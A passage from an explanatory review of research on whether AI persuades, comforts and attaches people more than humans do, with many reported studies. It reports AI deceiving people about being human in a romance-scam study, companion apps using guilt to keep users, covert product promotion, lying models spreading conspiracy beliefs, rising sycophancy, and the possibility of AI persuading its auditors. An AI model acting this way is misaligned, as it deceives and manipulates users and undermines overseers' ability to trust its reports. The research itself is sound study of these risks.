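The researchers think the fast AI persuades more because it fits more factual claims into the time available. An automated system counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation for the fast AI and about 12 for the slowed one. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the relationship also held among the human groups alone. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no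 longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

The number of claims alone doesn't explain the results. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about three claims to about four and a half. The slowed AI still made about twelve, yet it was no more persuasive than they were. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or perhaps being brief and slow makes a persuader less convincing for reasons besides the lost claims. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. It shows that the AI's lead depends on its output, and the number of claims is a good guess at which aspect of the output matters.

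The study also does not establish why more claims would persuade more people. Each claim might make the case slightly more persuasive. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

### Whether the claims are true

Participants were poor at noticing a persuader's errors (in signal detection terms, they had very little sensitivity). The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". A person may doubt a statistic without accusing anyone of lying, so this question could miss milder doubts. But inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated as accurate ones with a change of opinion and with the feeling of having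 learned a lot.

People showed this insensitivity with human persuaders as well as AI, so a machine's manner doesn't cause it. The difference was that the AI made many more claims. Whether that left people worse informed depended on the model, since some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

Making a model more persuasive seems to make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and a better prompt increased it by as much as 27%. Both methods worked by getting the model to use more information, and where they made it more persuasive,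 they also made it less accurate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when the researchers told it to rely on facts instead of tactics such as storytelling. This is probably because a model made to produce more facts runs short of accurate ones.

Some of this inaccuracy is avoidable. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Models permitted to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after the misleading conversations than after the honest ones. When told to use only accurate information, the models were far less able to promote the theories, though a listener cannot tell whether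 a model has been given that instruction. A later correction also undid the increase in belief.

### An exaggerated cue, or just a better case

There are three possible explanations for the AI's lead. The first is that the volume of argument is the exaggerated cue, like the red on the gull's bill. People have always taken a fluent supply of reasons as evidence that the speaker knows the subject, and an AI can produce reasons faster than any human could. The second is that the AI simply gives people more information, and they change their minds for ordinary reasons. The third is that people like talking to the AI and give way for that reason. Participants' ratings of their partners help assess this third explanation.

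When the AI was slowed down, the largest drops were in how strong participants found its arguments and how much they felt they had learned, about 11.8 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell less, by 6.8 and 6.4 points. If charm explained the AI's lead, these warmth ratings should have fallen most. The slowed AI also seemed more human than the fast one, by 7.5 points, but persuaded less, so the lead didn't come from a convincing imitation of a person.

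At least for political opinions, a personal approach seems to add little persuasive power. The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. In the *Science* study, tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect than training or prompting, which fits poorly with Mishra's idea that chatbots become so powerful by adapting to each user.

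The ratings don't rule out charm entirely. Participants found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and when the AI slowed down, its warmth ratings fell by more than half as much as its informational ones. Long, prompt replies may make people feel attended to. There is also a possible halo effect, since people who have just changed their minds may rate the whole conversation more favorably. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this concern about the donation experiment, where the AI scored higher on all 14 items. A direct test would vary the warmth of the messages while keeping the claims identical.

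The remaining candidate is the volume of claims, which does fairly well on the four tests in the first section. People respond to the number of claims when humans make them. The AI makes about eight times as many as coached debaters, and it drew a stronger response in a direct comparison. The harm is less certain because it depends on whether the claims are true, which people can't tell.

The comparison has the same weakness as Ross-Smith's with the painted card, because the natural stimulus was a reduced version of the real thing. The humans were strangers who could communicate only by text, with copying and pasting disabled. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that friends, doctors and others whom people already trust might do much better, as might salespeople or politicians. Speech would also change the comparison, since people talk faster than they type.

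A more basic problem with calling volume a supernormal cue is that a person who hears 37 relevant facts and moves further than someone who hears four may be reasoning perfectly well. The person might gain quite a lot from the extra facts, while the chick gains nothing from the extra stripes. Of the three explanations for the effect of claims, only the last, that people judge the case by the number of arguments, resembles a supernormal response. Researchers could test that explanation by padding a conversation with weak or repetitive claims and checking whether opinions keep moving.

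Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, would expect the informational reading to be right. He argues that most persuasion works by showing people evidence that something is in their interest, and that the easiest case to make is a true one. An AI could become superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both sides and explaining why, without any manipulation. If so, people could respond more strongly to AI than to humans, as the third premise says, without being wrong to do so. But this argument assumes people can tell true evidence from false, and the participants in these experiments mostly couldn't.

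The evidence supports the view that, in text exchanges with strangers on political topics, AI's advantage in changing opinions comes mainly from how much it says and little, if at all, from being liked. It doesn't show that persuading people through information is harmless.

### From opinions to actions

This account doesn't carry over to behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which language models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the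 second. Neither experiment included a human persuader, so these figures don't directly measure AI's advantage over people.

Versions of the AI that changed opinions more did not reliably get more signatures. In the first experiment, which had 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between their effects on support for the petition and on signing it was 0.05. In the second, which had eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. With so few points, moderate correlations in either direction remain possible. Opinions and signing differed more clearly in how they related to learning. In the first experiment, the more people said they had learned from a version of the AI, the more it changed their opinions (r = 0.87), but the amount they said they had learned had no detectable relation to how many of them signed (r = −0.15).

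Supplying facts about the issue was the most effective of the eight strategies at changing opinions and the least effective at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and asking for small commitments before larger ones raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already did. Many supporters may have needed encouragement to act more than they needed arguments.

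If information doesn't explain why people act, then something else about the conversation does, and it could be social. This reopens a question about the supernormal hypothesis that the opinion studies seemed to have settled. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI furthest above the canvassers on helping them plan (by 15.0 points) and on leading them from smaller commitments to larger ones (12.6). Its lead on giving concrete information about what a donation achieves was 10.3 points. Any good salesperson uses these techniques, and an AI may apply them more consistently. None of this is evidence of charm, but the case against charm rests on studies of opinions, and signing a petition or giving money is closer to relying on a system than changing an opinion is.

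### Why the laboratory lead has not shown up in the world

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found very little sign in the 2026 US midterm elections of the effects one would expect if AI can out-argue world champions. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans, who did about 90% of that spending, lost heavily and did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Foreign influence operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on such operations, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads to real audiences. Tadepalli concludes that the experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion", in which people have agreed in advance to listen.

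The election results are weaker evidence than they look. AI-generated advertisements are one-way messages, so they don't test conversation. Texting does, but few people have long exchanges. A partner in a company that sells the service told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts, which is 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted. If a campaign texted every voter and won a vote in one in ten of those longer conversations, which is a generous assumption, it would gain 0.05 to 0.2 percentage points. That is far too little to notice in a comparison with polls that were off by four points. So one would expect no visible swing even if AI were exactly as persuasive in the field as in the laboratory. The missing swing shows that the campaigns reached few people, but it is weak evidence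 about the effect on those they did reach.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that the laboratory results are real but thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75 once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is far smaller than one would expect from a superhuman persuader.

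Chatbots that people already use have their attention, which should make it easier to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of those then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them. The quiet arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

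This is the best evidence so far that laboratory effects don't transfer to everyday use, and it fits the mechanism that Hackenburg and colleagues propose, since a chatbot that must wait for a topic to come up and then be discreet about it makes only a few claims. But the effect may have been small because the topic rarely came up, or because the need for discretion weakened the arguments when it did. A shopping experiment in which the topic always came up suggests that discretion matters. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot instructed to promote certain products and hide that it was doing so got 40.7% of participants to choose them, about 20 percentage points fewer than when it could promote them freely.

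Linch, who writes for the research group Forethought, weighs the same evidence and places AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. This does not flatly contradict the experiments, because the rating covers much more than a 14-minute conversation. It takes in mass persuasion, building relationships, seizing attention and deception. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world than to results from "quite contrived set-ups".

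Linch also gives a reason to think that laboratory tests underestimate how persuasive AI is. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers in Zurich then secretly used the same model to post on the forum itself, where its accounts reached the 98th percentile. They did this partly by lying about who they were, claiming to be a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, among others. Most laboratories, for good reason, wouldn't allow that. Although the forum is a real-world setting, the attention problem doesn't arise there, because people go there to hear arguments. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI doesn't yet exceed the best humans at social influence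 but could soon.

The field evidence supports Simon and Tadepalli about campaigns, and Kalla's result suggests that a hidden agenda in an everyday assistant has less effect on political views than many people feared. The evidence is much less reassuring about people who have already decided to listen. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job is closer to Kalla's open conversation than to the eight weeks of hints. The same is true of an overseer who reads an AI's account of what it did and decides whether to accept it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI with aims of its own might use persuasion on the people auditing it. Those people can't ignore the message, and may get many plausible claims with little time to check them.

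## Whether AI can be more comforting and likeable than a person

Charm explained little of the AI's lead in changing opinions. The third premise, that people respond more strongly to AI than to one another, could still hold for how close they feel to a conversation partner, how well understood they feel, and whom they would rather turn to when something goes wrong. Researchers have compared AI with human partners on all three, nearly always in text. AI often does better, but the size of its lead depends on who the humans were and whether people knew they were dealing with a machine.

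### Closeness after fifteen minutes

Psychologists often use the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two people take turns answering increasingly personal questions, to make strangers feel close. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran a 15-minute text version with 492 students in Germany for *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. Participants answered eight questions and read their partner's answer to each one. The questions were either small talk or "deep talk", such as what their most treasured memory was or what they valued in a friendship. Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last.

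The researchers had collected the partner's answers beforehand from students in a laboratory and from PaLM 2, a now very old Google model, which they asked to reply as six invented students. In the first experiment, all 322 participants believed they were talking to a live human. After deep talk, closeness averaged 4.48 with the AI's answers and 3.85 with the human answers, a difference of just over a third of a standard deviation. After small talk, the human answers scored higher, 4.33 to 3.82, though that difference could be chance. Over both kinds of talk combined, there was no difference.

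Kleinert and colleagues had expected humans to win, and by a larger margin in deep talk. They attribute the AI's advantage to greater self-disclosure. A program that counts words about the self, emotions and social life scored the AI's deep-talk answers at 38.0 and the human answers at 32.3. Participants also felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher (r = 0.24). The two sets of answers were about equally long, so the AI didn't win by writing more, as it had against the debaters. But the deep-talk condition had only six human and six AI partners, and their answers may have differed in other ways too.

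The explanation is plausible because people who confide in a stranger risk ridicule or worse, while a language model faces no such risk and can invent a treasured memory whenever someone asks for one. That looks like an exaggerated cue of the kind used in the gull experiments. But a model could disclose too much, since Kleinert and colleagues point out that a stranger who discloses a great deal can seem unnatural.

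The human answers also had a handicap. The students wrote them in a room with other participants, aiming for about 90 seconds each, and had to avoid referring to anything the partner had said. In an ordinary conversation, picking up on what the other person has just said is most of the skill. (The AI's answers couldn't do this either, but it may have lost less by it.)

### Comfort from strangers and crisis volunteers

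Comparisons of empathy have tested AI against more skilled people. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) showed 556 people short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online workers in the first two of the four experiments, and from five volunteers on a Toronto crisis line in the other two.

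In the first experiment, readers who didn't know the source of each reply rated the AI's compassion at 4.08 out of 5 and the online workers' at 3.50, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. The crisis volunteers in the third experiment did no better than the online workers, scoring 3.47 to the AI's 4.08, and readers who didn't know the source preferred the AI's reply 74% of the time. The AI's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

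The volunteers were "expert" in a limited sense. They had trained to talk to people in distress by telephone, and a supplementary comparison found their written replies no more compassionate than those of the selected online workers. The readers were also rating comfort offered to somebody else.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, studied something closer to the experience of being comforted. In three experiments, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. In a fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives, and the researchers sent back replies to up to two of those situations. Participants rated the AI's replies higher even though they always knew whether a human or an AI had written them.

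The size of the AI's lead depended partly on which humans it was compared with, much as the red rod's lead over the gull's head depended on which models the chicks saw. On a seven-point scale, the AI led by 0.8 to 0.9 points when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. The lead shrank by about three quarters, to about 0.2 points, when Wenger and colleagues used the selected and trained writers from the earlier study. It was 0.26 points for the participants' own situations, where the human writers were ordinary online workers. The AI's replies also differed between experiments, so the quality of the human writing may not explain the whole drop.

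Wenger and colleagues found no robust lead for AI over the better human writers in how connected readers felt to the writer or how authentic the reply seemed. These two questions are closer to being about a relationship than the others, which are mostly about whether a piece of writing is kind.

### What the word "AI" takes away

Being told that a reply comes from a machine makes it less comforting. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. All the replies came from AI, but participants found those attributed to humans more empathic, supportive and authentic. They valued a supposedly human reply less if they suspected that AI had helped with it. Some would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value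 on human connection*.

In a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which Ovsyannikova and colleagues summarise, people who described a difficult situation felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones, but less heard when they believed the reply came from AI. When every reply was truthfully labelled, the two effects roughly balanced. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* (2024) found a similar pattern with stories. People empathised more with stories that ChatGPT had written to match their own than with stories by other people (4.30 against 3.96), but not significantly more once they saw who the author was. ChatGPT had an advantage, however, because the human authors hadn't written for that particular reader. When the researchers instead picked stories from an existing ChatGPT collection, readers empathised with them less than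 with human ones.

In their second experiment, Kleinert and colleagues also told some participants that they would be talking to an AI, but gave some of them answers written by humans. The AI label lowered average closeness after deep talk from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a human or an AI had written the answers. Participants who were told they had an AI partner also wrote shorter answers, about 182 words instead of 198, which may mean that they made less effort to get to know the partner.

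The claim in the study's title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human" is slightly too strong. The published averages imply that AI and human answers both scored about 3.7 when labelled as AI, so the AI's lead disappeared under that label. But the test of whether the label changed the size of the lead was inconclusive (p = 0.155).

The table compares the results when the researchers hid the AI's identity with the results when they truthfully disclosed both sources. The AI's closeness score under disclosure was calculated from the published averages.

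| Source | Measure | AI hidden | AI disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness after deep talk, from 1 to 9 | AI 4.5, human 3.9 | AI 3.7, human 3.9 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Preferred the AI's reply to a selected online worker's | 68% | 57% |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Preferred the AI's reply to a crisis volunteer's | 74% | 62% |
| Wenger and colleagues | Chose AI as the source before reading a reply | Not tested | 38% to 43% |

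The hidden column applies to confidence tricksters, while the disclosed column applies to users of companion chatbots and people who oversee AI systems, because they know they are dealing with an AI. In the disclosed column, people still prefer the AI's reply, but it produces no more closeness than a stranger does, and most people would rather hear from a human.

That last result comes from experiments in which Wenger and colleagues asked participants to choose, before each reply, between decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, depending on the experiment. In the first three experiments, both decks were free and produced a reply immediately, so neither price nor convenience favoured the human deck.

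Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Here people liked the AI's replies more but wanted the human ones more. The brooding gulls showed their preference by choosing between eggs, and by the standard of choice the human is the stronger stimulus.

The preference isn't strong, though. Participants who were curious about both decks would have alternated between them, pulling the average towards half regardless of which they preferred. In the first and fourth experiments, about a quarter of the participants chose AI most of the time. Those people may matter more to the supernormal hypothesis than the average does, because companion apps attract people who want them. The ratings also have a weakness, because people rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI's scores come from moments when someone wanted to hear from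 an AI.

Why people want the human reply is less clear. One possible reason is that they value comfort more when somebody has put time and effort into it. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort, and that this effect was stronger for human replies. But participants also thought that the AI had put in more effort than the humans, which is odd if they were thinking about how language models work. Perhaps they were judging how much effort a person would have needed to write the same reply.

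### A week of texting

We can learn little from single replies about what happens when someone talks to the same partner day after day. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied this by simulating the middle part of a romance-baiting scam. In such a scam, a stranger makes contact, spends weeks or months building trust, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. In one criminal operation of about 300 people that the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which consist mostly of friendly conversation.

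Twenty-two volunteers from a university community and related networks texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers disguised it with short messages, typing errors, delays of some minutes, and a module that got back in touch after a long silence. Both partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

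At the end of the week, while participants still believed that both partners were human, they trusted the AI more than the person, with average scores of 3.78 and 3.31 out of 5 (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, WIRED). The AI's lead was clearest in emotional trust and feeling connected. Its lead in perceived reliability was smaller and could be due to chance. Participants sent most of their messages to the AI. One called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive".

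On the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten of the 22 participants (46%) did so for the AI, compared with four (18%) for the human. Because the same people received both requests, an exact test for paired answers would find the difference significant at the usual threshold only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle game while the AI asked the participant to try a productivity app that it claimed to have written. Many people would install a new friend's app as a favour even if it didn't interest them.

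The paper says that the human partners came from the lead author's university and had six hours of training, although Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers, with months of practice, would probably do better. So the experiment shows that an AI can gain more trust in a week than a briefly trained person whose job that week is to be friendly. The result is still notable because the AI's messages were roughly 10 to 30 words long, even shorter than the replies that made the slowed AI lose its lead over the coached debaters. Over a week of texting, trust may come from persistence, since this agent kept coming back, and it doesn't seem to depend on the amount of text in each message.

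Only one participant realized unprompted that a partner was an AI. After learning that one of their partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but some participants had noticed signs at the time. One became suspicious because the replies were so nice and caring, asked the partner directly whether it was an AI, and believed its denial.

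A label's protection therefore depends on the AI admitting what it is. Greenberg reports a more recent test in which the researchers told newer models to pose as humans. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. Claude Opus 5 did not admit it when simply asked whether it was a bot, but did when told that deceiving people was unethical. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Greenberg that Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of the company's simulated romance scams. The researchers note that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money, which is much easier to recognise than the friendly chat before it.

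### Companions as "hyper" attachment objects

People who use companion chatbots know they are talking to a machine, but some become attached to it anyway. In a 2026 working paper, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School proposes an explanation that combines attachment theory with the idea of exaggerated cues. He argues that companions activate the ordinary attachment system and in some respects offer it more than a human partner can, and he calls them "hyper attachment objects". *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises the paper.

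Attachment in this sense has four marks:

- People try to stay physically or psychologically close to the other party.
- They are distressed when it is lost or unavailable.
- They turn to it for comfort under stress.
- They draw enough security from it to get on with the rest of their lives.

De Freitas argues that users of companions show all four. In a study of 14 users of Replika, a widely used companion app, people made talking to it part of their lunch breaks and bedtimes. In another study, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, whereas users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

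The Replika ranking is valuable because it compares AI with people's actual friends, while the experiments compared it with strangers. But a high ranking for the companion could reflect either a very strong bond with it or weak bonds with everyone else. People with few close friends may be more likely to start and keep using Replika.

De Freitas thinks AI companions exceed a human partner in offering instant access, steady affirmation and very little risk of rejection. Instant access is hard to classify as either a convenience or a stronger stimulus, because a child's attachment system responds to a caregiver who comes when called. Constant availability may therefore be the exaggerated cue itself. An experiment could separate the two by comparing an AI companion with people who work in shifts and answer just as quickly.

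De Freitas points out that AI companions behave as though they had feelings, and that users can come to feel responsible for them. This is nearly the reverse of what one might expect, which is that a chatbot has no needs and the user never has to give anything back. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all five used what he calls emotional manipulation tactics when a user was about to leave, such as making the user feel guilty or implying that they were not free to go. The nearest animal parallel is the begging of the cuckoo chick. A companion can exploit both the need for comfort and the urge to provide it in the same conversation, and it can stop seeming needy whenever that would put the user off.

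De Freitas thinks such attachment isn't always harmful, because reliable support can do people good. He expects problems mainly when a companion becomes inconsistent, such as after an abrupt update.

### Relationships with no natural end

Some features of AI companions aren't exaggerated human traits. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) describe 18 traits that might do harm, four of them in detail. They collected the traits from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, then drew causal paths from possible causes, such as commercial incentives, through the traits to possible harms, such as reduced autonomy. They state that these paths are hypotheses for others to test.

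The companion trait with the least human precedent is that the relationship has no natural end. Friends move away, drift apart or die, but a companion can carry on indefinitely, so the user has to end the relationship. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but worried about what would happen to it if they stopped talking. Other users have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting the account or leaving it idle. Programming the companion to die is not an easy fix, since children in the 1990s grieved for their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets that died of neglect. Knox and colleagues suggest a gentler ending based on the same toy, in which some well-kept Tamagotchis found a partner and left.

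An AI companion can also disappear because its maker discontinues the product, regardless of how the relationship is going. The other two traits that Knox and colleagues examine closely, high attachment anxiety and a tendency to make users protective, also occur in human partners, and AI companions could exaggerate them as supernormal stimuli usually exaggerate natural traits.

Endlessness removes occasions to stop, rather than attracting people as an exaggerated cue does. Even a companion no more likeable than an average friend could therefore take up far more of someone's time. If strong attachments form this way, comparisons of single conversations will miss it. The next section covers experiments that last a month.

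### How AI does on the four tests

People clearly respond to disclosure, attentiveness and kindness from one another, so AI meets the first test for a supernormal stimulus. It probably also meets the second, exceeding the human range, at least for disclosure, which Kleinert and colleagues measured in both human and AI partners. AI's patience and availability exceed that range almost by definition, but nobody has isolated their effect.

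The third test is whether AI draws a stronger response than a person in a direct comparison, and the results are mixed. People respond better to AI's written replies to someone's troubles than to replies from the human strangers tested, even when they know the source. They feel closer to AI than to strangers only when the AI is labelled as human and the conversation is deep. When they choose whom to hear from, they prefer a person. None of these experiments included a friend, a spouse or a good therapist, and all of them used text, without the voices and faces that companies are now adding. A friend can also help in ways that a written reply cannot, such as by coming to the hospital.

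So preferring an encounter with an AI does not show that a relationship with it would be better. The week-long texting study comes closest to a counterexample, but its result depended on hiding that the partner was an AI, and it compared the AI with people who had been strangers to the participants a week earlier.

There is even less evidence of harm. A scam can take someone's savings, but the loss comes from the lie and would be the same with a human liar. For someone who knowingly confides in a chatbot, the likely harms are spending less time with other people and trusting the system more than is warranted. Kleinert and colleagues tried to measure trust with a game in which participants could give real money to their partner, but nearly half gave the maximum, which left too little variation for a useful comparison.

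## What happens as an AI is made more sociable, and over weeks of use

The comparisons with human partners each gave the AI one fixed manner, and most lasted a single session. Ross-Smith learned more about her gulls by varying the thickness of the red rod. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) similarly varied how sociable a language model was, and their study ran for a month.

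### Setting the dose

The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, studied relationship-seeking AI. By this they meant a model that jokes, shows emotion, claims to have lived through things, discloses more about itself over time and signals that it is invested in the user. They used a steering vector to control how strongly the model behaved this way.

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is one more list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer:

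new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 they add the whole vector, and at −1 they subtract it, which makes the model cold and formal.

To find the vector, they had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and one avoiding it. A training algorithm then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the avoiding ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that was well behind the best models when the trial ran in spring 2025.

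In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations with a model steered at different strengths (λ). The model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. Steering also held up better than written instructions when simulated users asked the model to change its style halfway through. Prompted models' scores dropped by about four points out of ten, while a strongly steered model's scores changed by less than a quarter of a point. However, sycophancy rose steeply with λ, so people who got a friendlier model also got one that agreed with them more.

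The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Each talked to a model at one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1) for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A random half discussed their health, careers or relationships, and the rest debated government policy. In a separate random split, the model remembered earlier conversations with half of the participants. In another study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

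### Where the response peaks

The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones. Where participants answered repeatedly, it shows their average over the month. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Lead of relationship-seeking over relationship-avoiding models (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
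| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 |
| Relying on the AI, or wishing to consult it between sessions | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |

Most of these responses stopped rising at higher doses. Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderate dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Participants liked a fairly sociable model better than a cold or a very sociable one.

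Memory had almost no effect on appeal or attachment, although participants noticed it. They rated how well the model seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100 if it had memory and 33 if it didn't. Among people whose model had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions still seemed 13 points more personalised. So a sociable manner can make people feel known even when the system has no memory of them. This is another problem for Mishra's emphasis on adaptation to the individual.

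### What a peak means for the comparison with gulls

The response to a supernormal stimulus peaks beyond the natural range, but it can fall after that. Ross-Smith's gulls, for example, pecked less once the rod became very thin. The peak in this trial therefore doesn't by itself refute the supernormal hypothesis, although it does show that more sociability doesn't always draw more response, at least for the bundle of behaviours that the vector controls.

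We can't tell from this trial whether the AI was friendlier than people are, because no participant talked to a human. At a dose of +0.5, the AI might be friendlier than any stranger, or less friendly than an ordinary hairdresser. To measure human warmth on the same scale, researchers would have to recruit people to text the participants and collect the same ratings of those people.

The shape of the curve suggests that people respond to sociability more as they respond to hue than to loudness, most strongly when it is close to what is familiar. If so, a sociable AI could be somewhat more attractive than a sociable person, but not hugely more.

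The limit may be less firm than it seems, because the vector turns up humour, emotion, self-disclosure and interest in the user all at once, and these may have different effects. Suppose interest in the user adds 10 points of liking at half dose and 20 at full dose, while invented life experiences subtract 2 points at half dose and 15 at full dose. The net gain would be 8 points at half dose and 5 at full dose, so liking would peak before full dose. A designer who dropped the invented experiences and kept the interest would get the full 20. Nobody has yet tested the components one at a time, the way Ross-Smith did with the rod.

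The curve is also an average over the general public. Based on their attitudes beforehand, Kirk and colleagues classed 56% of their participants as "enthusiasts" for humanlike AI and 44% as "sceptics". The average could peak even if a minority's liking kept rising up to the highest dose, and those people are presumably more likely to download a companion app.

So simply exaggerating an AI's sociability fails, at least with this model. This is only partly reassuring, because developers have no reason to release the most effusive version they can build. They adjust a product until people like it, which would lead them to a moderate level of sociability.

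### Whether the highest dose is uncanny

Kirk and colleagues liken the fall at the top dose to the uncanny valley, a hypothesis from the 1970s that people feel uneasy about artificial characters that are almost but not quite human. A text chatbot has no visible body, so its mind would have to be what seems almost human. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* describes how that might work. People readily accept that machines have some capacity to plan and act, but regard them as unable to feel. A machine that seems to feel therefore conflicts with their idea of what a machine is, whereas one that plans well does not.

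One result from the trial fits this account. Participants' belief that AI systems really are conscious rose linearly with the dose, even though they liked the model less at the highest dose. People may have found the model at +1 the most convincing as a mind and liked it less for that reason.

However, *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) treated the uncanny valley as several hypotheses and found the evidence inconsistent. One is that people are disturbed when they can't decide whether something is human, which can hardly apply to participants who knew they were talking to an AI. Another is that a mismatch between human and artificial features disturbs people, which better fits an AI that reminisces about its childhood. The uncanny valley also implies that the response recovers as the resemblance becomes complete, but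 the trial stopped at +1 and may not have gone far enough to show a recovery.

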